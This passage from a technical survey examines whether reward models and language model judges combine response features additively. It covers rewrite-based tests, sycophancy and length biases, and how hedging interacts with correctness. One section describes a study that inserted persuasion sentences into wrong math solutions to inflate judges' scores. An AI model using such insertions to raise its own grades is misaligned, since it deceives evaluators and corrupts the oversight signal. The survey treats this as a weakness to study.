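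The second assumption is partial additivity. The attribute may interact with the prompt or with anything in Z, but not with anything that the rewriter disturbs. In the following invented scores, it does:

| | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 0 | 1.0 |
| Formal | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Suppose a formal tone adds 0.2 points to a response with typos and 1.0 to a clean one, so the contrast is 0.8. Suppose also that every original response contains typos and the rewriter always fixes them. The true effect of formality on these responses is 0.2, but RATE compares only clean versions and returns 1.0, five times the true effect. If half of the formal originals and half of the informal ones have typos, the true average effect is 0.6 and RATE still returns 1.0. The bias equals the contrast multiplied by the share of originals with typos.

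The cruder method, a single rewrite, does better here. When half the originals are formal, half are informal, and all have typos, it gives 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 for the informal ones and 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 for the formal ones. The average is 0.6, which is still wrong but closer than RATE's estimate to the correct value of 0.2.

The vowel experiment could not have revealed this problem, because Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect with or without typos, so the second assumption held by design. A stable estimate doesn't show that the assumption holds either. In the table's example, RATE returns 1.0 however many originals contain typos, even though the true effect changes. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions and say the theorem is meant to show that the approach can work at all.

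When the second assumption fails, RATE still estimates the attribute's effect in text that the rewriter has cleaned up. A developer whose reward model will mostly score polished language model output may care more about this effect than about the effect in messy human writing.

The first assumption can fail as well. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had language models grade rewrites on a scale of 1 to 10. When a language model rewrote responses without that paper's method for guiding the edits, its rewrites averaged 9.38 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. A second grader's averages were 9.44 and 8.43. These grades measure overall quality, not accidental changes, but they suggest that a rewriter may not add and remove attributes equally well.

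### When the treated and untreated effects differ

If scoring is additive and each edit changes the attribute by the same amount, the effect is the same for every response. The average effect for responses that have the attribute (ATT) then equals the average effect for those that don't (ATU). Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially. This hints at an interaction, since the attribute might matter more in the kind of response that already has it.

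In the earlier example, the average effect of hedging was −0.56 when 80% of the answers were correct and +0.16 when 20% were. If 80% of the plain answers and 20% of the hedged answers are correct, the ATU is −0.56 and the ATT is +0.16, and the gap comes entirely from the interaction.

An additive reward model can also produce a gap between the ATU and the ATT. The earlier model that responds only to length adds 0.6 points for the second hundred words and 0.3 for the third. A rewriter might lengthen a 100-word response to 200 words, then shorten it back to 100. It might shorten a 300-word response to 200 words, then lengthen it back to 300. The ATU is then 0.6 and the ATT is 0.3, purely because of curvature. A gap could also come from sampling error, or from a rewriter that removes an attribute less thoroughly than it adds one.

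An equal ATT and ATU do not rule out an interaction. If half of the plain answers and half of the hedged answers are correct, both averages are −0.2, even though hedging helps half of the answers and hurts the other half. Comparing the two averages detects an interaction only if the feature that modifies the effect is more common in one group than in the other.

A sharper test would run RATE separately on correct and wrong answers and subtract one estimate from the other. RATE's second assumption allows W and Z to interact, so the method permits this as long as the rewriter doesn't change whether an answer is correct. Both sets of answers should respond to the same questions, because otherwise a difference between easy and hard questions could be mistaken for an effect of correctness.

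### What one-feature tests leave out

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to study five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and produced a pair of responses to each query, one with more of the feature than the other. Four reward models, three language model judges and human raters chose between the two responses, with three human ratings per pair.

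Bharadwaj and colleagues report skew, which is how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often it disagreed with the human majority. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For the reward models, miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure, which human raters also liked. The language model judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while the human raters preferred it about 50% of the time.

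These figures show that the models respond to each feature, often differently from people. They can't show whether jargon lowers the score less in a structured response, or whether length helps only when the response is specific, because no pair varied two features independently. Skew also counts how often one version scores higher but ignores by how much. In the worked example, the reward model prefers the hedged version of every wrong answer and the plain version of every correct one, so its skew towards hedging equals the share of wrong answers in the audit set (the responses used for the test). If half of the answers were wrong, skew would be 50% and the model would look indifferent to hedging. The share of wrong answers changes as a policy trains, which is one reason to repeat such tests during training.

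If scoring were additive and each edit changed only the intended feature, always by the same amount, a reward model would prefer the edited version in every pair or in none. The skew rate for length is 60.1%, which is far from both. Added length may raise scores on some prompts and lower them on others, which would be an interaction. But the rewriter also chose what to add to each response, and some of its additions were probably worse than others. Separating these explanations would take several rewrites of each response and independent edits to a second feature.

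Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by training on edited pairs. They took preference pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward model to prefer the chosen response. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and the human raters' fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed.

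In all the edited training pairs, however, the feature appears in a response that raters had already rejected. These pairs are consistent with either a flat penalty for jargon or one that applies only to poor responses. The lower skew on the test pairs shows that the training affected other responses too, but without good and bad versions of the same response, we can't tell whether the penalty depends on quality.

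### Do persuasion techniques add up?

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did combine edits, although they studied language model judges rather than reward models. They tested seven persuasion techniques by inserting sentences such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" into wrong solutions to mathematics problems from six benchmarks. The 14 judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, and all of them gave inflated scores in some conditions.

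Hwang and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of techniques on one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and published the results for the ten most effective pairs. They report that combining two techniques can more than triple the effect of a single one. Additive scoring also predicts a larger effect from two techniques, so a test for interaction has to compare the combined effect with the sum of the two single effects. This comparison is possible because the published scores cover the original solution, each technique alone, and both together. The table below gives five of the ten pairs, with score increases averaged over the six benchmarks and rounded.

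| Techniques | Sum of single effects | Effect of both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency and identity | 0.14 | 0.27 | +0.13 |
| Majority and identity | 0.10 | 0.23 | +0.13 |
| Authority and consistency | 0.13 | 0.25 | +0.12 |
| Flattery and consistency | 0.12 | 0.19 | +0.07 |
| Reciprocity and consistency | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.04 |

"Consistency" refers to the judge's supposed past verdicts, "identity" to its role as a logical model, "majority" to popular agreement, and "reciprocity" to the effort that went into the solution. Averaged across all ten pairs, using two techniques together raised the score by 0.22 points, while their separate effects added up to 0.12. The combined effect exceeded the sum in 59 of the 60 comparisons (ten pairs on each of six benchmarks) and equalled it in the other.

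For these pairs and this judge, the effects were more than additive. But the 60 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same problems, original scores and single-technique scores. Hwang and colleagues also chose the ten pairs for their large combined effects, which favours positive contrasts, and they report no error bars. The other 11 pairs could have contrasts near or below zero.

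Even if the contrasts are real, the techniques may not be reinforcing each other. A judge might deduct 0.1 points for irrelevant sentences, no matter how many there are. A response with both techniques would then lose 0.1 points, the same as a response with either one alone, and every contrast would be +0.1, close to the observed average. The score would still be non-additive in the techniques, but only because it is nonlinear in the number of irrelevant sentences. Adding two sentences that use the same technique, or replacing one of the two techniques with a neutral sentence, would help distinguish these explanations.

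A change of scale could also remove the interaction from the averages, because each technique raises the score whether or not the other is present. Finally, every solution was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion raises scores more for wrong solutions than for correct ones, which is the interaction that would matter most to someone relying on the judge.

### Features with more than two levels

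Length and many other features come in degrees, so testing only four combinations can miss an interaction in the middle of the range. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 extra points only to responses of medium length with a moderate number of bullet points. An investigator who tests only short and long responses, each with few or many bullet points, gets four identical scores and a contrast of zero.

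*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures for such cases, though its rewards don't score text. Rusu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, on the paths of visitors walking through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. The main features were the visitor's distances from the exhibits.

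To check whether two distances interact, they hold the other features at their medians, vary the two distances over a grid, and fit the additive approximation

reward ≈ overall mean + row effect + column effect.

The residual is the actual value minus this sum. Row and column effects can follow any curve, so curvature in one feature alone leaves no residual. In the example of medium length and moderate bullet points, the grid covers three lengths and three bullet-point counts, and its mean is 0.1. The middle row and the middle column each add 0.2, so the sum at the centre is 0.5. The actual value there is 0.9, which leaves a residual of 0.4.

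The other measure is the mixed second difference, which summarises each pair of features in one number:

R(high, high) − R(high, low) − R(low, high) + R(low, low).

This is the interaction contrast with two chosen levels of each feature, here 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It needs only four values, but it can miss interactions that the residual would reveal.

Rusu and colleagues found visible residuals only in their hyperbolic models, which compute reward from a distance in curved space. That alone is weak evidence about the visitors, because the hyperbolic reward formula makes features interact, while two of the simpler models are additive by construction. A neural network, which could have learned either pattern, showed no clear residual. They therefore checked whether pairs of exhibits with large second differences were also pairs that the same visitors tended to approach. In the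 hyperbolic model that best predicted the paths, the correlation was 0.52.

Their significance test would also suit studies of reward models because it accounts for overlap between pairs. The 13 exhibits make 78 pairs, but each exhibit appears in 12 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent gave a p-value of about 0.000001. Shuffling the exhibit labels 10,000 times and recomputing the correlation each time, which preserves the overlap, gave 0.0026. Contrasts between named features overlap in the same way, since each feature appears in many pairs.

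A grid takes more work with text than with a gallery. For a gallery, an investigator can set a distance to any value and hold the rest fixed. With text, combining five lengths with five degrees of hedging requires 25 versions of every response, and the rewriter may change other features in each one.

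## What regressions on preference data show

Editing responses requires new texts for every pair of features, but millions of recorded preferences already exist. A researcher can fit an additive model that predicts those preferences from named features, then add interactions between the features and check whether the predictions improve. In the largest such comparison, they barely improved. That comparison and most of the other evidence in this section use people's choices. Some of the evidence comes from language model judges, and none comes from the scores of a deployed reward model. A strong interaction can also leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so this test can miss it.

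### Adding interactions step by step

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people received them, such as prizes, acceptances and upvotes. They compared increasingly flexible models on three tasks. In two of them, the task is to predict which answer to a question won a bounty, a reward of reputation points that a user offers for a good answer. One covers 23,498 answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other covers 23,972 on its mathematics counterpart. In the third, the task is to predict which of 6,600 stories on a Reddit writing forum drew the most upvotes.

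Automated methods proposed the criteria used as features, for example by showing a language model successful and unsuccessful texts and asking what separated them. A program or a language model judge then scored every text on each criterion. The story criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and whether the prose reads smoothly aloud. There were 85 criteria for the programming task, 59 for mathematics and 60 for stories.

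The first model is a weighted sum of the criteria. The second replaces each straight line with a spline, so it can fit curvature but is still additive. The third adds up many small decision trees, each of which applies at most two yes-or-no tests before contributing a number. Each tree can combine at most two criteria, so this model allows only pairwise interactions. The last two models use trees with up to four and up to six tests.

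The scores below are AUCs on held-out data. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen non-preferred one.

| Model | Stack Overflow bounties | Mathematics bounties | Story upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.658 |
| Additive splines | 0.774 | 0.718 | 0.654 |
| Trees, up to two questions | 0.776 | 0.720 | 0.655 |
| Trees, up to four questions | 0.776 | 0.720 | 0.643 |
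| Trees, up to six questions | 0.776 | 0.720 | 0.639 |

Replacing splines with pairwise trees gained 0.002 or less on every task. This gain may not come from interactions, because trees fit curves as a series of steps, which may suit some criteria better than splines do. Trees with one split are additive, so comparing them with two-split trees would have isolated the effect of interactions. The gains are also about as small as the variation from dividing the data differently for testing, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.0025.

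Each bounty task had more than 23,000 answers, which gave the models a reasonable chance of detecting common interactions. The story task is less informative because it has only 6,600 stories, while its 60 criteria form 1,770 pairs. The deeper trees did worse than the linear model on this task, which suggests that they were fitting noise. Readers' tastes may well contain interactions that the sample is too small to reveal.

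Spangher and colleagues ran into the same problem when they split texts into subgroups and fitted separate weights in each, so that a criterion could matter in one kind of story and not in another. The AUC fell from 0.670 to 0.612 for stories, and from 0.646 to 0.619 for predicting which papers a machine learning conference accepted. Each subgroup had 5 to 25 times less data than the full model, so its weights were much noisier.

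### What the criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the same preferences directly from the text. On a different evaluation split from the one in the table, it scored 0.804 on Stack Overflow bounties, compared with 0.787 for the criteria, and 0.733 on mathematics bounties, compared with 0.714. Spangher and colleagues consider gaps below about 0.02, like these two, too small to rely on. On stories, however, the language model scored 0.792 and the criteria 0.665, a gap more than 60 times the largest gain from pairwise interactions.

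Most of the text-reading model's lead came from information that the criteria scores didn't contain, rather than from a better way of combining them. Spangher and colleagues used boosted trees to predict the model's scores from the criteria. For stories, the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of only 0.53. Adding the unexplained part of the scores to the criteria model raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.773.

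Some of that information may have little to do with the writing. Early stories in a thread get more readers, and a model given only when and where each story appeared reached an AUC of 0.829, higher than the model given the text of the stories. Comparing only stories with similar positions in their threads reduced the text-based model's lead by about 30%.

A short description could convey much of what the list of criteria missed. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without access to its popularity. With 76,867 stories, a model trained on the descriptions alone reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full text. When two annotators read texts that the criteria had underrated, they often pointed to clear writing or a twist.

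In these results, omitted features look like a bigger problem than omitted interactions between the listed features. But a regression that leaves out plot twists can't test whether a twist works better in a short story than in a long one.

### A larger gain that mixes two causes

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a larger gain from a flexible model. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings unrelated to the PRISM study of judges' instructions in the previous section. Up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and a participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses.

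Chen and colleagues computed features such as length, lists and headings, refusal phrases and similarity to the prompt. A linear model using these features, along with the identity of the language model and the response's position on the screen, ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Boosted trees raised this by 1.11 percentage points.

About a third of the gain came from changing what the model was trained to predict, not from the trees' flexibility. The original linear model predicted ratings, while the trees predicted which of two responses would win. Training a linear model to predict winners gained 0.35 points, and replacing it with trees gained another 0.76 (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10).

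That 0.76-point gain could come from curvature, from interactions between two features, or from interactions between a feature and the language model that wrote the response. Because the trees compare pairs, they could also have learned rules that no single score per response can express, such as ignoring length unless one answer is twice as long as the other. Chen and colleagues did not fit an additive curved model, which would have separated curvature from the other causes. Even if the whole gain came from interactions, they would improve accuracy by only about one pair in 130. The same data do contain an interaction with the prompt, since length had a larger weight for longer prompts.

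### Why feature importance is a poor substitute

Some researchers look for interactions by measuring how much a fitted model relies on them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk of this approach. In the study, 50 people made a total of 750 comparisons, each time choosing which of two emails they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. The study therefore covers when people want help, not which responses they prefer.

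Lai and colleagues gave several models the four features and their six pairwise products. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the products received 61.7% of the feature importance. But average accuracy across four kinds of model was 59.5% with the products and 59.7% without them. Lai and colleagues explain that the products repeat information the single features already carry. For example, effort × urgency can be 1 only when effort is 1, so a tree that splits on the product is partly splitting on effort.

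The 61.7% is also close to the 60% that products would receive if all ten inputs were equally important, since six of them were products.

The accuracy comparison is also weak, because removing the products makes only the logistic regression additive. A random forest, boosted trees or a neural network can still learn an interaction between effort and urgency without being given their product. The logistic regression's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 58.0%, or about five comparisons out of 750. The experiment is too small to show whether the preferences contain interactions, whichever measure one uses.

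### Stronger interactions in reviewers' ratings

In contrast, Kitch and Shah found a large departure from additivity in ratings of scientific papers. Their data include 75,859 reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference. Each reviewer scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. When the other two scores were 1 or 2, one more point on a criterion went with an overall rating about 0.4 higher. When they were 3 or 4, it went with a rating about 1.2 higher. A nonlinear effect of a single criterion can't explain this difference, because both averages cover the same one-point steps.

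Kitch and Shah's fitting method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. They penalise departures from the best linear function and choose the size of the penalty by testing on held-out reviews. For the conference reviews, the best penalty was zero, and the purely linear model had the highest held-out error of all the versions they tried.

These interactions are much larger than those in Spangher and colleagues' data, possibly because the reviewers had only three criteria and scored the papers themselves, so the regression used the judgements they were actually combining. But a reviewer who has already decided to accept a paper may also adjust its criterion scores to match, and the regression can't show whether the scores or the decision came first.

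The scale matters too. Spangher and colleagues predicted yes-or-no outcomes, while Kitch and Shah predicted ratings on the conference's own scale. One more point on a criterion raises the rating for weak and strong papers alike, so stretching the lower part of the rating scale might remove the interaction. Kitch and Shah's definition of a generalised additive model permits such a change of scale:

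overall rating = F(h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + ...).

Here x₁ and x₂ are criterion scores, h₁ and h₂ are increasing curves, and F is an increasing function of the whole sum.

Kitch and Shah also consider models that add products of the curves, such as h₁(x₁) × h₂(x₂). These allow only certain kinds of interaction, because each criterion must use the same curve in every term. Linear models give the simplest example of such a constraint. If an evaluator prefers scores of (1, 2) to (2, 1), a linear model must give the second criterion more weight, so it must also score (2, 3) above (3, 2), even though a real evaluator might care more about the second criterion for weak papers and the first for strong ones. Kitch and Shah prove that even their models with products face constraints of this type. The trees in Spangher and colleagues' comparison are more flexible, since every pair of criteria can have its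 own pattern. If adding interactions to a model doesn't improve its predictions, this therefore rules out only the kinds of interaction that the model could represent.

Kitch and Shah also fitted reviews by GPT-4o, a language model judge. Each further point for presentation raised GPT-4o's overall rating by less than the one before when a paper's other two scores were 2, but by more when they were 3. The human reviewers' lines were nearly straight in both cases. The change in GPT-4o's curves is consistent with an interaction, but their shape is uncertain because GPT-4o used a narrow range of scores.

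### How a strong interaction can leave accuracy unchanged

Noise in people's choices limits how much any model can improve. Kitch and Shah measured this limit with 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rated six aspects of their stay and the stay overall. Their method reduced the squared prediction error from 0.245 to 0.217, or 12%. No function that rises with the six ratings could have brought the error below about 0.204, because guests who gave identical ratings on all six often gave different overall ratings. The method therefore removed 69% of the avoidable error. Some of that reduction came from curvature, so it doesn't measure interactions alone, but it shows that a modest gain in prediction can reflect a large correction to the preference function. Spangher and colleagues' AUCs of about 0.77 similarly don't show how much of the remaining error any model could remove.

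Even a strong interaction has little effect on average accuracy if the features rarely occur together. Suppose that 1% of responses combine two features, and that the combination adds 3 points beyond the features' separate effects. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response. If the responses in those pairs are otherwise evenly matched, an additive model predicts the winner 50% of the time, and a model with the interaction predicts it 95% of the time. Overall accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, about the size of the gain from boosted trees in the PRISM data. If only 0.1% of responses have the combination, the rise is 0.09 points. An interaction that adds so little accuracy can still matter for RLHF, because training can make a rare combination common.

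Adding an interaction to a model may also fail to improve its accuracy if the interaction can't be estimated accurately. In the PRISM data, participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. The average length effect was 0.23 in units of each person's own spread of ratings, and its standard deviation across people was 0.17. This is a large interaction between a feature and the rater. Yet giving the model separate feature weights for each person, learned from that person's other conversations, changed accuracy by −0.02 points. The median participant had only six conversations. Chen and colleagues simulated people with differences of the observed size and estimated each person's length weight twice, from separate halves of their conversations. The correlation between the two estimates was just 0.04. Interactions between features that rarely occur together are hard to estimate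 for the same reason.

Errors in the feature labels hide interactions more than they hide single effects. Spangher and colleagues had their judge score the same texts again with reworded criteria. For the typical criterion, the agreement between wordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for stories and 0.62 for conference papers. If two criteria are independent and so are the errors in their labels, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities:

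- for stories, 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71
- for conference papers, 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38.

A regression on the conference papers would therefore recover about 62% of a single criterion's effect but only 38% of an interaction's, and the rest would look like noise.

Fitting the same sequence of linear, spline and tree models to a reward model's scores, rather than to people's choices, would remove the noise from raters. Spangher and colleagues came close to this when they predicted their text-reading model's scores from the criteria, but they used boosted trees to see how much the criteria could explain, not to compare additive and interacting effects. Until someone makes that comparison, regressions on human choices are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a reward model could learn an interaction that isn't in its raters' preferences or miss one that is.

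### The additive correction in Arena's leaderboard

One widely used regression assumes additivity rather than testing it. Arena is a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard estimates each model's strength with a Bradley-Terry regression. To keep models from climbing by writing long or heavily formatted answers, Arena adds style terms:

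log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + ...

Each d measures how the two responses differ in one style feature, and each γ is the fitted effect of that difference. The original features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. A later version, sentiment control, added emotional tone and emoji. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, as if the two responses had the same style.

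The correction assumes that a given difference in length changes the log-odds of being preferred by the same amount for every prompt and pair of models, whether the answers are correct or wrong. It also assumes that length and formatting don't change each other's effects. Suppose instead that being longer adds 0.8 to the log-odds when the longer answer is correct and nothing when it is wrong. If three quarters of the longer answers are correct, the regression would estimate a length effect of about 0.6. The adjusted ranking would then leave a model whose long answers are always correct with 0.2 of its length bonus, and would subtract 0.6 from a model whose long answers are always wrong, even though that model got no bonus.

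Even the length term is not quite a difference between two scores, because Arena divides the difference in length by the total length of the two responses and then standardises the result. Before standardisation, a 200-word answer leads a 100-word answer by 0.33, and a 400-word answer leads the 200-word one by 0.33. If each answer had its own length score, the 400-word answer would lead the 100-word one by 0.67, but Arena's formula gives 0.60. This small discrepancy comes from the formula, so it is not evidence about voters.

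The length coefficient can also absorb some of the value of the useful detail in longer answers, and adjusting for length then removes that value from the model's strength. Adding a product term, such as length × correctness, would test one of the additive assumptions, but someone would have to label which answers are correct.

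## Hedging, agreement with the user, and correctness

Question-answering benchmarks label the correct answers, so researchers can use them to test directly whether correctness changes the effect of another feature. Fein and colleagues used four of these benchmarks to study how five reward models score hedging and agreement with the user. A reward model can rank hedged and plain answers the way the researchers want only if hedging and correctness interact in its scores. They seem to interact in the four newer models, though a large penalty for hedging mostly hides this. The published rates for agreement don't show whether correctness changes its effect.

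### Why the desired ranking requires an interaction

Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of answering a question should order four versions of an answer like this:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

A hedge makes a correct answer less useful and a wrong answer less misleading. Suppose scoring is additive, so that hedging adds the same number of points, h, to every answer. For a correct answer to score higher without the hedge, h must be negative. For a wrong answer to score higher with the hedge, h must be positive. An additive score therefore can't produce both rankings, and if h is zero, the hedged and plain versions tie.

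A reward model that follows the strict ranking therefore has a negative interaction contrast on every scale. The invented scores from earlier sections (2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5) follow this ranking.

The ranking assumes that the reward model knows which answers are correct. If it gives an answer a probability p of being correct, the invented scores imply that hedging should change the expected score by

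−0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 − 1.2p.

A hedge should then help when p is below one third and hurt when p is above it. In practice, a developer can hope for an interaction between hedging and the reward model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

### How five reward models scored hedged answers

Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score correct and wrong answers with and without an expression of uncertainty in front. Three of the models come from Skywork, one comes from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model based on DeBERTa. The benchmarks contain about 27,000 questions in all and cover school mathematics, academic subjects, factual questions with plausible wrong answers, and a mixture of reasoning tasks.

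Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, where accuracy is how often the correct answer scored higher than an unhedged wrong one. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the unhedged wrong answer beat the hedged correct one more than half the time. These drops are not evidence of an interaction, because a fixed penalty for hedging would cause them whenever it exceeded the correct answer's lead in score.

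Fein and colleagues then removed the hedging direction from each model's last activation, using the projection described earlier. The average fall in accuracy shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. They also compared the plain and hedged versions of the correct answer, splitting the questions by whether the reward model ranked the plain correct answer above the plain wrong one. After removal, averaged over the four benchmarks, the models preferred the plain version on 59% to 72% of the questions they ranked correctly, but on only 33% to 48% of the others. On mathematics, however, two of the Skywork models still preferred the plain version even when they ranked the answers wrongly. Fein and colleagues conclude that the preference now follows the model's true uncertainty.

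Part of that split could be a selection effect, because both comparisons use the score of the plain correct answer. If the scores of the plain correct, plain wrong and hedged correct answers were three independent random numbers, the plain correct answer would beat the hedged one two thirds of the time when it also beat the plain wrong one, but only a third of the time when it lost to the plain wrong one. This is close to the published split, even though random scores reflect neither knowledge of the correct answer nor an interaction between correctness and hedging. DeBERTa gives a reason to suspect such an effect, since its accuracy is near chance and it still shows a split of 59% to 40%. Real scores for two versions of the same answer are correlated, which would weaken the effect but not eliminate it.

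Comparing all correct answers with all wrong ones avoids the selection. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the plain version won, averaged over the benchmarks. The figures for wrong answers follow directly from the published win rates. Those for correct answers are estimates that combine the two halves of the split, weighted by each model's accuracy.

| Reward model | Correct, before removal | Wrong, before removal | Correct, after removal | Wrong, after removal |
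|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 62 | 66 | 49 | 54 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95 | 95 | 53 | 40 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95 | 87 | 63 | 36 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 89 | 74 | 62 | 30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97 | 95 | 58 | 40 |

Before removal, every model preferred plain answers whether they were right or wrong. After removal, the four newer models, but not DeBERTa, preferred the plain version of most correct answers and the hedged version of most wrong ones, which is the desired ranking. Random variation in wording wouldn't produce this difference between correct and wrong answers.

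### Did the penalty hide an interaction?

The removal could have created this interaction or uncovered one that was already there. If the plain version leads by a wide margin on average, its win rate is close to 100% even if its lead is much smaller for wrong answers than for correct ones. Subtracting a constant from both leads would then make that difference visible in the win rates without changing the interaction contrast.

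Converting the win rates to log-odds roughly corrects for this ceiling. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the gap between correct and wrong answers was about 1.0 before removal and 1.1 after. For AllenAI's model it went from 1.0 to 1.3, and for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.5 to 0.7. Most of the interaction in these three models seems to have been present before removal. For the smallest Skywork model, the gap went from almost zero to 0.5, but both rates were at 95% before removal, so a small error in either would change this result.

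In one case the interaction was visible in an unmodified model. On the benchmark with plausible wrong answers, AllenAI's model scored the hedged version higher for 63% of wrong answers, but it scored the plain version of the correct answer higher on 85% of the questions it ranked correctly.

The conversion to log-odds assumes that leads have the same spread for correct and wrong answers, which may be false. The removal also subtracts a different amount from each response, so it could have added some interaction. The average scores of the four versions, before and after removal, would settle whether the features interact, which win rates can't do.

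### Stated confidence

Fein and colleagues ran a second experiment in which answers ended with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". Across questions, they computed the rank correlation between whether the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score and which of the three labels it scored highest on that answer. They also removed the directions for the three confidence levels at different strengths, where a strength of 1 removes each component completely.

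| Reward model | No removal | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first column is some of the best evidence in this area against additive scoring. In an additive reward model, each label would add a fixed amount to the score of any answer, so the same label would always score higher and which one did couldn't correlate with anything. All four newer models had positive correlations before any intervention. The selection effect described above doesn't arise here, because the comparison between labels doesn't reuse the score of the unlabelled answer.

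However, the labels were attached only to correct answers. The correlation shows that a label's effect depends on whether the model can answer the question, not on whether the answer it is scoring is correct. A reward model that recognised every correct answer would always prefer "high" and get no credit on this measure.

When the directions were removed completely, the correlation more than doubled for both Skywork-Qwen models but fell by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. Fein and colleagues suggest that a model without a strong bias towards high confidence may use the same directions to represent real confidence, so removing them destroys useful information. Projection at half strength helped AllenAI's model and left Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. At a strength of 1.5, the projection reverses the component instead of deleting it, and almost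 all the correlation in the newer models disappeared. Since the best strength differs between models, a developer would need labelled answers to choose it.

### Where the penalty may come from

Human raters are one possible source. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to write cautiously, assertively or in their usual way. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the responses, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

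| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Usual | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious responses and 9% in assertive ones. If raters deduct points only for errors they notice, a mistake lowers the score of a cautious response more than that of an assertive one. This interaction has the opposite sign from the one in the desired ranking. If raters deduct one point for each error they notice and all the marked errors are real, correctness raises the score by 0.57 points in a cautious response and 0.09 in an assertive one, a contrast of about +0.5. A reward model that learned its raters' preferences perfectly could therefore learn the wrong interaction.

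Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and of overall quality. They note that the causal direction is unclear, because good responses may seem more assertive to people.

A reward model could also learn a flat penalty on hedging from raters who make no mistakes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models, found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so the odds of being wrong were about 2.6 times as high for hedged answers. For a reward model that can't check an answer, a hedge is therefore evidence of error. If the model's score tracks the log-odds of being correct, and the hedge is independent of its other evidence, then by Bayes' rule every hedged answer loses the same amount, log 2.6 or about 1 point. This additive penalty is useful for comparing different answers, but it is a mistake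 when both responses contain the same answer, as in Fein and colleagues' test.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench. Reward models favoured the high-confidence version of both preferred and rejected responses, though the bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score. A flat bonus for confidence would explain these results, but counts of which version won can't show whether the bonus was the same size for good and bad responses.

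### Training the interaction into the reward

Leng and colleagues corrected the bias by fine-tuning the reward model on four versions of each pair, with this loss:

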